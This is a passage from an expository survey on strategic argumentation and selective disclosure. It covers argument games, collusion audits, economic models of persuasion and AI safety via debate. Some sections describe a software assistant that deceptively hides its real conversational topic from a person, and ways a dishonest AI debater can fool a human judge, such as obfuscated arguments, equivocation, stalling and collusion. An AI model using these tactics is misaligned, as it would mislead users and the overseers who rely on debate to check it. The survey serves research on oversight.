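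The government wins with a net payoff of 20 without ever mentioning the photograph, its best evidence. Unlike the players in earlier sections, who hid arguments that hurt their case, the government hides one that supports its own.

The example also shows a weakness of looking only one move ahead. After the other side denied the news reports, neither side had established anything. If both had stopped there, the government would have had a draw worth 50. It continued because it expected to get 100 − 30 = 70 by mentioning the chemicals, but it did not consider the reply about medicine. Oren and colleagues suggest lookahead and opponent models as extensions. They also find it counterintuitive that the government loses utility for information that its opponent revealed. An agent using their method can win an argument that it would have lost if everyone had disclosed everything. They leave open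 how to treat an agent that lies by committing itself to something it believes to be false.

Revealing a question can also put the asker at a disadvantage. *A Formal Framework for Deceptive Topic Planning in Information-Seeking Dialogues* (Brännström, Dignum and Nieves, 2023) describes a software assistant that tries to get information a person may be unwilling to give. It hides its real topic until the person seems ready to talk about it. The idea comes from nurses who start with lighter topics to build trust.

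The assistant scores the person's willingness to discuss each topic between 0 and 1. Topics can raise or lower each other's scores, and the assistant learns these connections from what the person says. It may open a topic only when that topic's score lies between two bounds. The lower bound is meant to respect the person's willingness, and the upper bound limits how much the assistant can build it up. The score for the hidden topic must also never fall from one step to the next. In one example, the assistant wants to ask an elderly person about loneliness, the hidden topic, but starts with grandchildren.

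Brännström, Dignum and Nieves call this a type of deceptive strategy, although the assistant asserts nothing false. The lower bound only partly protects the person. Someone who is happy to talk about grandchildren has not agreed to a conversation planned to lead to loneliness, and might have declined it if the assistant had disclosed the plan at the start. Brännström and colleagues use this example to illustrate the method but don't test it on people.

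### Betraying the client

Players who argue on behalf of someone else, as lawyers do, can be dishonest towards their own clients as well as towards their opponents or the people they talk to. In the dialogue about the stolen ID card, Governatori and colleagues imagine that the accused bribes the prosecutor's representative not to say that only the accused was near the scene. The accused then has no reason to mention facility A, and nobody discovers that he lied about the card.

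Collusion and espionage are two kinds of corruption in dialogue games. In collusion, the players agree in advance who will win, and the other player loses on purpose. In espionage, one player secretly learns the other's private arguments. Both break the rule that private arguments stay private, and both leave only indirect traces in the dialogue.

One of their examples of collusion fits an extended version of the burglary trial. The prosecutor has the charge and the night train. The defence has the alibi and two more arguments: a notice at the station announced that the train was cancelled, and the railway's log shows that every train ran that evening. The log defeats the notice, so it weakens the defence's case.

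| Turn | Honest play | Collusion |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecutor | the charge | the charge |
| Defence | the alibi | the alibi and the log |
| Prosecutor | the night train | the night train |
| Defence | the notice | no useful move left |
| Winner | defence | prosecutor |

The colluding lawyer gives a good alibi and seems only to have said too much. When all five arguments are considered together, the charge is accepted. Collusion, unlike honest play, therefore leads to the verdict that the full set of arguments supports, but the lawyer has still betrayed the client.

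### Resistance to corruption

A player can easily lose on purpose if nobody is watching, but colluders who want to avoid detection have to make the game look normal, which may require a difficult search. Maher (2016), in *Resistance to Corruption of Strategic Argumentation*, compares this search with the one an honest player faces. He took the idea from Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick, who argued in 1989 that people may be less likely to manipulate an election if working out how is too hard.

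Maher defines three decision problems. Under grounded semantics, their complexity is as follows:

| Problem | Who has to solve it | Question | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desired Outcome | an honest player, at each turn | Is there a selection of my private arguments that achieves my aim now? | NP-complete |
| Winning Sequence | colluders | Is there a sequence of legal moves that leaves the chosen loser without a move? | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
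| Winning Strategy | a spy | Is there a strategy that wins whatever the opponent plays? | PSPACE-complete |

Σ₂ᵖ is a complexity class one level above NP. A typical problem in it is to decide whether there is a choice such that an easily checked condition holds for every response. Colluders need a sequence of moves such that every selection of the loser's remaining arguments fails. They control both players, so they don't have to prepare for unexpected moves along the way. A spy's problem is harder because the spy controls only one player and needs an answer to every reply, then to every reply to that answer, and so on.

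Maher calls a game *resistant* to a kind of corruption if exploiting that corruption is computationally harder than finding an honest move. This comparison assumes that the complexity classes between NP and PSPACE are distinct, which most complexity theorists believe but nobody has proved. Governatori and colleagues use a stricter standard, under which exploiting the corruption must be harder than playing the whole game honestly. Under grounded semantics, the game is resistant to both collusion and espionage by either standard.

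A game's resistance to espionage and collusion also depends on how the judge evaluates the arguments. Under *stable semantics*, an acceptable position is a set of arguments that do not attack one another and that together attack every argument outside the set. There may be several such sets. Maher found that if the proponent needs her argument to be in all of them, arranging a collusive game is no harder than finding an honest move for her. The game then resists espionage but not collusion.

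### What hardness does not prevent

These results describe how the difficulty grows in the worst case as the number of arguments increases. Governatori and colleagues acknowledge that this may not reflect how hard the problems are in practice, and call for experiments to find out.

The difficulty of computing a dishonest strategy offers almost no protection in small disputes. A player's available moves depend only on which arguments have been put forward and whose turn it is, so if each side starts with ten private arguments, there are about two million possible positions. An ordinary computer can work backwards through all of them and find a collusive sequence or a spy's winning strategy whenever one exists.

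Colluders in a large dispute need a sequence only for their own case, and it may be easy to find even if no method works quickly for every case. For example, the lawyer in the burglary trial can see without a computer that the railway's log would ruin the defence.

The hardness of espionage is even less reassuring, because the Winning Strategy problem requires a strategy that is certain to win, while a spy benefits from anything that improves her chances. A defence lawyer who has seen the prosecutor's file and found no mention of the night train can safely rely on the alibi. Without solving a hard problem, she has learned that q, the chance in the earlier inequality that her bluff will fail, is close to zero.

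Honest play is also hard. Finding a move is NP-complete, so an honest player may overlook one and give up. A colluder who ignores a winning move can therefore claim to have made the same mistake.

### Standards for honest play

An outside auditor could instead set standards for the players' behavior and check whether they met them. Maher (2020), in *Corruption and Audit in Strategic Argumentation*, requires that obeying a standard never stop a player from improving her chances of winning. If it did, a colluder could explain any violation as an attempt to win.

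The first standard is that a player must move if she can. It isn't enough to catch the lawyer who volunteered the railway's log, because that lawyer has no useful move left at the end. Governatori and colleagues consider three further standards that would catch this lawyer:

- **Never play an argument that attacks another of your own unplayed arguments.** This is too strict, because a player's only good reply may have this effect, and she would then have to give up.
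- **Play the smallest number of arguments that achieves your aim.** This can force a player to make a losing move.
- **Play nothing superfluous.** A move is *subset-minimal* if leaving out any part of it would make it fail. The colluding lawyer breaks this standard, because the alibi alone would have defeated the charge.

Maher shows the problem with the smallest-number rule in a game where the opponent must defeat two of the proponent's arguments, C1 and C2. The opponent can attack both with one argument, E, or play D1 against C1 and D2 against C2. The rule requires him to play E, which the proponent then defeats with an argument F to win. If he had played D1 and D2, F would not have been enough to save her. Similarly, a lawyer answering two eyewitnesses could say that the street was too dark for anyone to see, or give a separate reason to doubt each witness. The first answer is shorter,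 but it fails completely if the other side shows that the street lights were on. Both answers are subset-minimal, since neither contains anything the lawyer could leave out.

Requiring subset-minimal moves never puts an honest player at a disadvantage. Maher proves this by comparing a move S that achieves the player's aim with a larger move that adds unnecessary arguments U. Suppose she plays only S. If her opponent makes a reply that U would have prevented, she can play U on her next turn and achieve her aim again, so he has revealed his reply and gained nothing. If his reply would have worked against the larger move too, she can include U in whatever she plays next. She therefore loses nothing by holding U back, while playing it early might help her opponent or ruin one of her own later arguments.

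An auditor can check from the public record whether a move is subset-minimal. Under grounded semantics, verifying that a move is minimal can be hard in the worst case, but anyone who finds a smaller selection that works can easily prove that the move is not minimal. To check that the loser had no move left, an auditor would need to see the loser's private arguments. Governatori and colleagues suggest that the client might make this check instead, so that the arguments can stay private.

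The second standard also makes collusion harder to arrange, because colluders must now find a sequence in which every move is minimal. Maher proves that under stable semantics this requirement makes the game resistant to collusion for all the aims he considers, including those for which it wasn't resistant before.

### Collusion that no standard can expose

Colluders can still obey both standards. In another of Maher's examples, the proponent wins as long as she never plays argument H. She can play H when it is a legal and minimal move, and she and her opponent can then arrange for her to lose. Anyone reading the record would see only that she chose the wrong reply.

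Maher, Governatori and colleagues use a game with four arguments to show that adding more standards can't solve the problem. The proponent plays the disputed argument A, and her opponent can answer with either B or C. The proponent wins after one answer and the opponent wins after the other, so colluders can decide the result by choosing between them. Maher argues that any standard that restricted this choice would fix the outcome and so could not be justified.

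This explanation leaves out a step. A standard that forbade the losing answer would not harm an honest opponent in that one game. But a standard can depend only on the public arguments and the player's own, and which answer loses may depend on arguments the other player is hiding.

Suppose a defence lawyer can save the alibi with either of two arguments, but each would undermine a different argument she has in reserve. Which reserve argument she will need depends on the prosecutor's next move. Forbidding either choice would sometimes make an honest lawyer lose a case she could have won, so a justified standard must allow both. A colluding lawyer who knows what the prosecutor has in reserve can deliberately choose wrongly, and the record would look the same as if she had guessed honestly. An auditor who examined many of her cases might become suspicious if she always chose wrongly, since an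 honest lawyer would sometimes guess right.

Governatori and colleagues conclude that standards seem able to expose all collusion only if the game is *determined*, meaning that every way of playing by the standards leads to the same winner. They know of one semantics, *naive semantics*, that makes games determined for most of the aims they study. Its acceptable positions are the largest sets of arguments without internal attacks, and the arguments the players hold decide who wins as long as each player moves whenever possible. An unexpected result would therefore reveal corruption or incompetence. But Governatori and colleagues consider naive semantics unsuitable for strategic argumentation because the players' choices would not affect who wins.

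## Debates before a judge who sees only part of the evidence

Concealment helps a speaker only if the judge draws the wrong conclusion from what she hears. In argumentation mechanism design, the judge takes the submissions at face value, so an argument that nobody submits does not affect the verdict. Economists have studied a more suspicious judge, who knows what each speaker wants and considers why he has not said more. In their models, speakers can choose which evidence to show but cannot fabricate it.

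### Silence as bad news

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a monopolist who sells apples in closed boxes. Buyers can see that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples, and they know the seller has counted them. The seller may say as much or as little as he likes, but nothing false, because buyers can check his statement after the sale at no cost. If he says "at least six", they conclude there are exactly six, because with seven he could have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, they conclude the box is empty. His best choice is to state the exact number.

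An example with restaurant hygiene grades shows how buyers reach this conclusion. Suppose a restaurant can post its grade or keep it private, the grades 1 to 5 are equally common, and diners will pay more when they expect a higher grade.

1. If no restaurant posted its grade, diners would expect a 3 everywhere. Restaurants with a 4 or a 5 would gain by posting.
2. Diners would then know that a silent restaurant had a 1, 2 or 3, and would expect a 2. Restaurants with a 3 would gain by posting.
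3. The silent restaurants would now have a 1 or a 2, and diners would expect 1.5. Restaurants with a 2 would gain by posting.
4. Only restaurants with a 1 would have no reason to post, so silence would reveal the grade.

Economists call this process unravelling. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) proves a similar result for a salesman with several pieces of data about his product. If the buyer responds to every report in her own interest, the salesman discloses everything relevant to her decision, because she assumes the worst about whatever he withholds. This result does not depend on which arguments attack which, as the strategy-proof rules for argumentation do, but it requires a lot from the judge.

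### When silence is safe

Unravelling can stop if any of these assumptions fails:

- The judge knows that the speaker has the evidence. Milgrom notes that his buyer can, in effect, verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". The judge in the insurance claim can't do this, which protects the householder who hides the key.
- Disclosure is free. Otherwise a speaker may hide even good evidence, as the government did with its satellite photograph.
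- Somebody can check what the speaker discloses. Grossman's example of a claim that nobody can easily check is a doctor's boast that he is the best ulcer doctor in the world.
- The judge knows what the speaker wants. Otherwise she cannot tell which omissions are bad news.
- The judge has time for all the evidence. Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few of the salesman's observations. In one equilibrium, he reports the most favourable ones, and she assumes that the rest are no better than the worst he reported. She allows for his selection but can't tell whether the remaining data are mediocre or terrible.

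Doubt about what a speaker knows can also hurt the speaker. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026) consider a speaker who publicly announces one test but can then run more in private and reveal only the results he likes. If the audience is unsure enough about how many extra tests he can run, and he would be tempted to run them, he does worse than if he could commit to running only the announced test.

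The judge must also be suspicious enough. Jin, Luca and Martin tested this in a laboratory with 324 people in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (2015). A sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and either disclosed it or said nothing. The receiver then guessed the number. Senders earned more when the guess was higher, and receivers earned more when it was closer to the secret number.

About 95% of senders with a 4 or a 5 disclosed it, but most senders with a 2 kept quiet. Silence was their most profitable choice, because receivers guessed too high when they heard nothing. Receivers knew that senders almost never disclosed a 1, but they underestimated how often senders disclosed a 2 or a 3. Many people who hid low numbers skilfully as senders were still too trusting as receivers.

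Jin and colleagues found that behaviour eventually matched the theory when players switched roles at random and learned the true number after every round. Switching roles without learning the number was not enough, even when players were later told how often senders disclosed each number. Experience is therefore unlikely to make a judge suspicious enough if she rarely learns whether her verdicts were right, as in most court cases.

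### What an opponent adds

An opponent could help the judge by revealing what a speaker leaves out. Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, find that competition between speakers may be unnecessary if the judge is strategically sophisticated and well informed about the issues and the speakers' interests. If the judge is neither, competition is not generally enough. But when the speakers' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition reduces the judge's need for prior knowledge and suspicion.

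According to one result in *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011), all the information comes out if, whatever the facts are, at least one speaker wants them known. In a dispute with one winner and one loser, an omission that changes the verdict always hurts one side. That side can correct the omission only if it has the missing evidence, and the insurer could not do so because it did not know about the key.

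Competition can even reduce disclosure when speakers can reveal facts only about themselves. In Gentzkow and Kamenica's example, two companies each sell a drug that has a 20% chance of working well for a given patient. Half the patients always buy the drug that looks better, and the other half buy only if a drug is more likely than not to work well for them. Each company can publish a test that tells every patient whether its drug will work well for them.

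Each company sells to 25% of patients if neither publishes and to 34% if both do. If only one publishes, its sales fall to 20% and its rival's rise to 40%, because patients who always buy something switch to the untested drug when they learn that the tested one won't work well for them. Each company therefore does better by staying silent, whatever the other does, and patients learn nothing. If the companies could also test each other's drugs, each would want to expose its rival's failures, and full disclosure would be an equilibrium.

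Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) show in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* that when disclosure is costly, adding speakers can leave a listener worse off, because each speaker may disclose less when others are also providing information. Gentzkow and Kamenica's results assume that no speaker can drown out the others with useless messages, an assumption that fails when the judge's time is limited.

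### Five musicians and two arguments

In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) ask how a judge with limited time should run a debate. Their model has five "aspects", each favouring one side. We can picture these as five musicians in a band, numbered from left to right. A fan says the band played well, and a critic says it played badly. The judge missed the concert and wants to side with the fan exactly when at least three musicians played well.

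Each of the five musicians is equally likely to have played well or badly, independently of the others, which gives 32 equally likely cases. Both debaters know how everyone played. An argument proves how one musician played. The fan can present only good performances, the critic can present only bad ones, and neither can lie. Glazer and Rubinstein allow the judge only two arguments. With three, she could ask the fan to prove three good performances and would never be wrong.

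They compare three procedures, assuming that both debaters argue as well as they can under the judge's rule:

| Procedure | A rule with the fewest wrong verdicts | Wrong verdicts in 32 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Only the fan speaks, giving two arguments | The fan wins if both musicians are from the group 1, 2, 3, or if they are 4 and 5 | 4 |
| Both give one argument at the same time | The critic wins if his musician is next to the fan's, counting 5 and 1 as neighbours | 5 on average |
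| The fan gives one argument, then the critic answers | The critic wins if he gives one of the answers that the rule specifies | 3 |

When only the fan speaks, a judge who accepts any two good performances is wrong in all ten cases where exactly two musicians played well. She makes fewer errors if she divides the musicians into two groups and requires both good performances to come from the same group. Any three musicians include two from the same group, so a good band always wins. A bad band wins only in the four cases where exactly two musicians played well and both are in the same group.

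When the debaters speak at the same time, in ten cases each has to guess which musician the other will name. Each side wins half the time, so the judge makes five mistakes on average.

The best procedure lets the critic answer the fan. Glazer and Rubinstein give this rule:

| The fan proves that this musician played well | The critic wins by proving that one of these played badly |
|---|---|
| Musician 1 | Musician 2 |
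| Musician 2 | Musician 3 or musician 5 |
| Musician 3 | Musician 4 |
| Musician 4 | Musician 2 or musician 5 |
| Musician 5 | Musician 1 or musician 4 |

Suppose musicians 2, 3 and 5 played well. The fan names 2. The critic can win only by showing that 3 or 5 played badly, and he can't. The judge can therefore conclude that all three played well, although the fan proved only one good performance. The critic's failure to give a winning answer is informative because the judge knows he would have given one if he could, just as diners know that a restaurant would have posted its grade if the grade were good.

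Three mistakes remain. The fan wrongly wins when only 1 and 2 played well and when only 3 and 4 did, and wrongly loses when only 1, 3 and 5 did.

### Why an argument's force depends on what it answers

Under this rule, one reply can be weaker than another even if both prove equally much. Suppose the fan says that 1 played well and the critic answers that 3 played badly. The judge has heard one argument for each side, but she sides with the fan. If 2 had played badly, the critic would have said so and won, so 2 must have played well. The band then needs only one more good performance, from either 4 or 5, which has a 75% chance.

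If the critic answers with 2 instead, the chance that the band was good is only 20%. The fan would have opened with an unanswerable argument if he had one, so his choice of 1 also counts against the band. In *A Game Theoretic Approach to the Pragmatics of Debate*, Glazer and Rubinstein use such calculations to check that the judge would still want to follow the rule after hearing the debate, and for this rule she would.

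The order of the arguments matters too. If the fan names 3 and the critic answers with 1, the fan wins again, so neither argument is a good answer to the other. This violates Glazer and Rubinstein's debate consistency principle, under which, if x wins when y answers it, y cannot also win when x answers it.

They prove that every optimal rule violates the principle. An optimal rule can have at most eight combinations of an opening argument and a winning answer, but five musicians form ten pairs, so in some pairs neither argument answers the other.

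People also seem to judge a counterargument by the argument it answers. Glazer and Rubinstein asked students at Tel Aviv University to imagine debating whether education had improved in the world's capitals. Their opponent had cited a decline in Bangkok, and they could cite an improvement in only one city. Half of 38 students chose Manila over Mexico City, Cairo and Brussels. When another group had to answer an argument about Amsterdam, 78% chose Brussels. In a debate about which television channel was better, 69% of 58 students thought a report about Wednesday answered one about Tuesday better than a report about Thursday did.

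Glazer and Rubinstein suggest that listeners take a distant answer as a sign that the speaker had no closer one. The surveys support this only indirectly, because they record which answer students found persuasive, not whether listeners who think this way reach better verdicts.

People are unlikely to use a rule as intricate as the one for the musicians, and Glazer and Rubinstein expect real rules to be expressible in everyday language. For the five cities, such a rule might require a debater to answer a Far Eastern city with another Far Eastern city, and any other city with one from outside the Far East. This rule produces seven wrong verdicts. Hearing a single speaker present two cities from the same group produces only four, so the judge would do better not to hear the opponent than to use a rule this crude.

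### Feature debates

Unlike Glazer and Rubinstein's judge, the judge in Kovařík and Carey's *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) infers nothing from the debaters' choice of what to say. Kovařík and Carey study how far the winning answer in an AI debate can be from the truth. They consider Dung's frameworks less useful for this because those frameworks take the arguments and their structure as given, whereas Kovařík and Carey study how arguments relate to facts about the world.

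In one model, called a *debate game*, both debaters see the question and the true state of the world. They choose their answers at the same time, then take turns arguing. The judge can make one check before dividing a fixed reward between them. The outcome is the answer of the debater who receives more, and the *debate error* is the distance between that answer and the truth.

A *feature debate* is a simple debate game in which the world is a list of features w₁, w₂, and so on, each a number from 0 to 1. The debaters argue about the value of a function f(w), also between 0 and 1. Each debater makes N arguments, and each argument reveals one feature. The judge can check any one feature, so a debater who lied would be caught if the opponent pointed out the lie. Kovařík and Carey therefore consider only true statements.

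The judge starts with correct probabilities for the possible worlds. Her final belief is the average value of f across the worlds that fit the revealed features, weighted by their probabilities:

f̂ = E[f | the revealed features]

The judge calculates her estimate, f̂, as if the features had been revealed at random, although the debaters chose them. If the debaters answered a₁ and a₂, the first receives |f̂ − a₂| − |f̂ − a₁| and the second receives the negative of that. This rewards debaters for predicting what the judge will believe, which may not be the truth.

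If the answers differ, one debater tries to raise the judge's belief and the other tries to lower it. When both argue optimally, the judge ends with one of two beliefs, depending on who speaks first. The last speaker has the advantage, so the final belief is never higher when the debater trying to raise it speaks first than when that debater speaks last. Kovařík and Carey prove that when the order is random, the best answers are exactly those from the lower of these two beliefs to the higher. The debate error can therefore be as large as the distance from the truth to the belief further from it.

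If the question depends on at most N features, the error is zero, because either debater can reveal all of them alone. One more feature can raise the error to 1, the largest possible value.

### Confusing the judge and stalling

Some questions are much harder to argue from one side than from the other. Suppose the question is whether a company followed all three of its safety procedures, and the judge initially gives each one a 50% chance of having been followed. The company followed all three, but each debater can reveal only two facts. The debater arguing yes can confirm two procedures, while the opponent talks about irrelevant matters. The judge still gives the third procedure a 50% chance, so she ends up only 50% confident in the correct answer. If she had initially thought each procedure was very unlikely to have been followed, her confidence would have stayed close to zero.

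Other questions keep the judge uncertain or make her change her mind repeatedly. Kovařík and Carey consider features that are either 0 or 1, and ask whether the number of ones is odd. If both values are equally likely, the judge's belief stays at one half until she has seen every relevant feature. If neither debater can reveal all of these features alone, both do best to answer "one half", which is never correct. If ones are rare, the judge always expects to see no more of them, so each one revealed moves her from near certainty in one answer to near certainty in the other. The last speaker can then decide the outcome.

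Kovařík and Carey suggest checking for this problem by reversing the order of speaking. If the rewards change substantially, the debate is probably not tracking the truth, because the judge's final beliefs under the two orders cannot both be close to the truth.

A losing debater can also stall by raising a real problem that the opponent can resolve. For example, the defence in a trial might point out that the seal on an evidence bag was broken. The prosecution must then use a turn to show that an officer broke it and resealed the bag in front of witnesses. Both statements are true, and together they don't make the case stronger or weaker, but the prosecution has lost a turn that it needed for something else. Kovařík and Carey show that explaining away one such argument can take several turns. A debater with enough of these arguments can keep the judge from hearing the evidence that matters.

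### True statements and a wrong verdict

A time limit can produce a wrong verdict even if nobody stalls. Kovařík and Carey analyse debates in which each feature is independent evidence for or against a claim. For each feature she hears about, the judge multiplies the odds of the claim by the probability of finding that feature if the claim is true, divided by the probability of finding it if the claim is false.

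In a hypothetical burglary case, the judge begins with even odds of guilt. A footprint matches the accused's shoe, and a match is four times as likely if he is guilty as if he is innocent. Four other facts are each half as likely if he is guilty: the police found no stolen goods at his home, he had no cuts from the broken window, a neighbour saw his light on, and his car had not moved. All the other available facts are irrelevant. The correct odds of guilt on all the evidence are therefore 4 × ½ × ½ × ½ × ½ = ¼, or a 20% chance.

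Each debater does best to present the strongest evidence first. The prosecution has only the footprint and then turns to irrelevant facts. The result depends on how long the debate lasts:

| Arguments per debater | Odds of guilt on what the judge has heard | Judge's belief that he is guilty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 × ½ = 2 | 67% |
| 2 | 4 × ¼ = 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 4 × ⅛ = ½ | 33% |
| 4 | 4 × 1/16 = ¼ | 20% |

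When each side made one argument, the judge believed that the accused was probably guilty, although all the evidence together made this unlikely. Both statements were true and neither side could have chosen a better one, so a ban on lying would not have changed the verdict. Under the scoring rule, a debater who accurately answered 20% would also have lost by 0.47 to one who answered 67%.

Being more suspicious would not help the judge either. She could infer that neither side had stronger evidence than it showed, but not how much evidence the defence had left. She could have heard the same debate if the defence had only one helpful fact, and in that case 67% would have been correct.

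Reversing the order of speaking would not reveal the error, because the debaters would still present the same two items. Kovařík and Carey also use the strength of the evidence already heard to limit how much the unheard evidence could matter. If the judge knows that only five items are relevant and that debaters present their strongest first, she knows that each of the three unheard items has a factor between ½ and 4. The correct odds could still be anywhere from one-eighth of hers to 64 times hers, so the chance of guilt could be between 20% and 99%.

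Stronger guarantees are possible when the judge knows that most features matter very little. Kovařík and Carey consider questions where the first feature can account for at most half of the range of possible answers, the second for a quarter, the third for an eighth, and so on. Each argument reveals one binary digit of a feature. If a debater makes ten arguments and concentrates on the most important digits, he can keep the error below about 19% of the range, whatever his opponent does. (The formula in the paper gives 12.5%, but a slip in the last step of the proof means that the argument supports only the larger figure.)

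Another solution is to let debaters make claims without proving them. Kovařík and Carey consider such claims critical to the success of debate. In their example, the debaters disagree about whether a photograph shows a dog or a cat, and the judge can look at only one pixel. One debater says that a brown patch is the dog's ear, and the other says that it is the collar of a white cat. They make increasingly specific claims until they disagree about the colour of a single pixel, which the judge can check.

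Glazer and Rubinstein use an example with five musicians to show how much debate can help a judge who sees only part of the evidence. The fan names three musicians who he says played well, and the critic wins only if he can prove that one of them played badly. The judge never makes a mistake, although she hears at most one piece of proof. The fan can lie but gains nothing by it, because the critic knows how everyone played and wants to win.

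The defence in the burglary case could use its single turn the same way, listing all four facts and inviting the prosecution to disprove any of them. If the prosecution could not disprove any and the judge therefore accepted the list, she would reach the correct figure of 20% after one argument from each side.

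## The claim that the honest debater wins in AI debate

In the musicians example, an informed opponent challenges a claim and the judge checks one point. AI debate would extend this approach to questions that people cannot answer or check on their own. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed it in *AI safety via debate* as a way to train AI systems. Developers often train a system by rewarding answers that people rate highly, but this stops working once people can't tell a good answer from a bad one. In a debate, a second system earns its reward by showing the judge what is wrong with the first system's answer.

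### The protocol

The simplest version works as follows:

1. Two AI systems, Alice and Bob, see a question.
2. Each states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the debate and decides which of them said the most useful true thing.
5. The rewards are zero-sum.

The debaters, Alice and Bob, can be copies of one model that improves by playing against itself. The model needs the debate only during training, so users can later take its opening answer without running a debate.

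In one of Irving and colleagues' examples, Alice and Bob debate where someone should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate follows this single line of argument, leaving out considerations such as beaches and the weather, and a debater who abandons it loses. If Alice had answered "Bali" with "Hawaii", she would have conceded that Alaska was not the best choice.

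The judge sees only a tiny part of what the debaters could have said, but if both are strong, she can assume that each chose the best arguments available. Glazer and Rubinstein's judge similarly learns from what the critic fails to say. Irving and colleagues compare this to the game of Go. A novice cannot evaluate two experts' moves, but can count the score at the end and conclude that the winner is probably the better player.

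The proposal relies on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question. If it does, they hope both debaters will do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they can.

### A false count traced to one number

Irving and colleagues show how a debate can expose a lie about a calculation too large for the judge to repeat. In their example, the question is how many prime numbers there are in some range. Alice gives a total, then a count for each half of the range. Bob challenges one half, Alice divides that half in the same way, and so on.

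For example, Alice says there are seven primes from 1 to 16, but there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13).

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | Her counts for the two halves | True counts | Bob challenges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 4 and 3 | 4 and 2 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 2 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 9–12 |
| 9–12 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1 | 9–10 |
| 9–10 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 9 |

Alice has now committed to the claim that 9 is prime. The judge divides 9 by 3, and Alice loses. She could have put the error somewhere else but could not have avoided it, because her counts for the two halves must add up to her total. If the total is wrong, at least one half is wrong too. If she had said six and given the correct count for each half, Bob would have had nothing to challenge.

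Each round halves the range, so 16 numbers take four rounds and a million take about twenty. The judge does a few additions and tests one number.

### What the complexity theorem says

To see how far this could extend, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time. On its own, H can answer only questions that are easy to compute. If one debater may show it a solution, it can answer any question in NP. If Alice proposes something and Bob looks for an objection, it can answer questions of the form "is there an x such that, for every y, H approves?" With more turns, the question becomes

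∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …)

where q is the question, Alice chooses x₀, Bob chooses x₁, and so on. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the size of the question, questions of this form cover all of PSPACE. The theorem states that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in the debate gives the right answer.

This result is much weaker than it may sound. We can choose a judge to suit the problem, and the theorem assumes that this judge never makes a mistake. It also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. Irving and colleagues call the theorem an analogy and do not expect real systems to solve every problem in PSPACE.

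To conclude that an honest debater would win in practice, we need five premises:

- Every false case has a flaw that the debate can narrow down to something checkable.
- The honest debater can find the flaw without much more computation than the dishonest one used.
- The judge recognises the flaw once she sees it.
- Training leads the debaters to play close to the equilibrium.
- The debaters do not cooperate against the judge.

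### Flaws that no single step contains

Narrowing a debate to one step works only if some step is wrong. A dishonest debater can sometimes avoid having a wrong step by changing the meaning of a word. For example, she might argue that a drug is safe because trials found no serious side effects. If the debate narrows to the trials, she uses "serious" to mean life-threatening. If it narrows to the conclusion, she uses it to mean anything that needs treatment. A judge who sees only one branch finds nothing wrong with it.

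In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates between people in which such ambiguity was a problem. Their remedy is *cross-examination*. The organisers save a copy of the debater when she makes a statement, and her opponent can later ask the copy what she meant. The copy doesn't know which branch the debate has followed, so it can't pick the meaning that suits that branch. To deal with claims that are individually true but misleading together, Barnes and Christiano also let the debaters argue about which answer is better given everything said in the round.

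Chance creates a similar difficulty. Suppose Alice claims that a gambler will win a hundred even bets in a row, and describes each win. Every win is plausible, so a judge who checks one bet finds no error, although the whole sequence is almost impossible. Irving and colleagues left this problem open. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) solve it in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* by no longer letting Alice choose the outcomes. She states the probability of each event, and each debater supplies a number between 0 and 1. The fractional part of their sum determines the outcome. If either debater picks a number at random, the result is random too, so the other can't steer it.

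The objection is harder to answer when knowledge comes from experience. An engineer may know that a design will fail because she has seen hundreds like it, without having a step-by-step argument a layperson could check. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues worry in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) that this applies to AI research, where good judgement about which projects to pursue may be hard to defend by deduction. Irving and colleagues would have the judge reward a debater who admits ignorance and can justify it. This may prevent a wrong verdict, but it leaves the judge without an answer that the debaters may know.

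### Obfuscated arguments

In the debate about primes, Bob had to know which half Alice had miscounted. With 16 numbers, he can count the primes himself. With a range of 2ⁿ numbers, the best algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite takes time on the order of 2 to the power n/2, which is infeasible once n is in the hundreds. Their theorem avoids this problem by assuming Bob has unlimited computing power.

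Barnes and Christiano found that dishonest debaters can exploit this limit in ordinary debates. They call the tactic an *obfuscated argument*, a long argument that both debaters know is wrong, although neither can find the error with reasonable effort.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a published number with 617 digits. Fast tests show that it is not prime, but finding its factors is far harder. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors, picks a number X, and argues that there is no factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these statements is false, but he cannot say which because he has no feasible way to work out enough about the factors.

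The honest debater can say only that there is a mistake somewhere in the dishonest argument, and the dishonest debater can say the same about the honest debater's proof that the test for primes works. If the judge picks steps to check, the honest argument always passes, but the dishonest one almost always does too. She could tell them apart only by checking so many steps that there would be little point in holding a debate.

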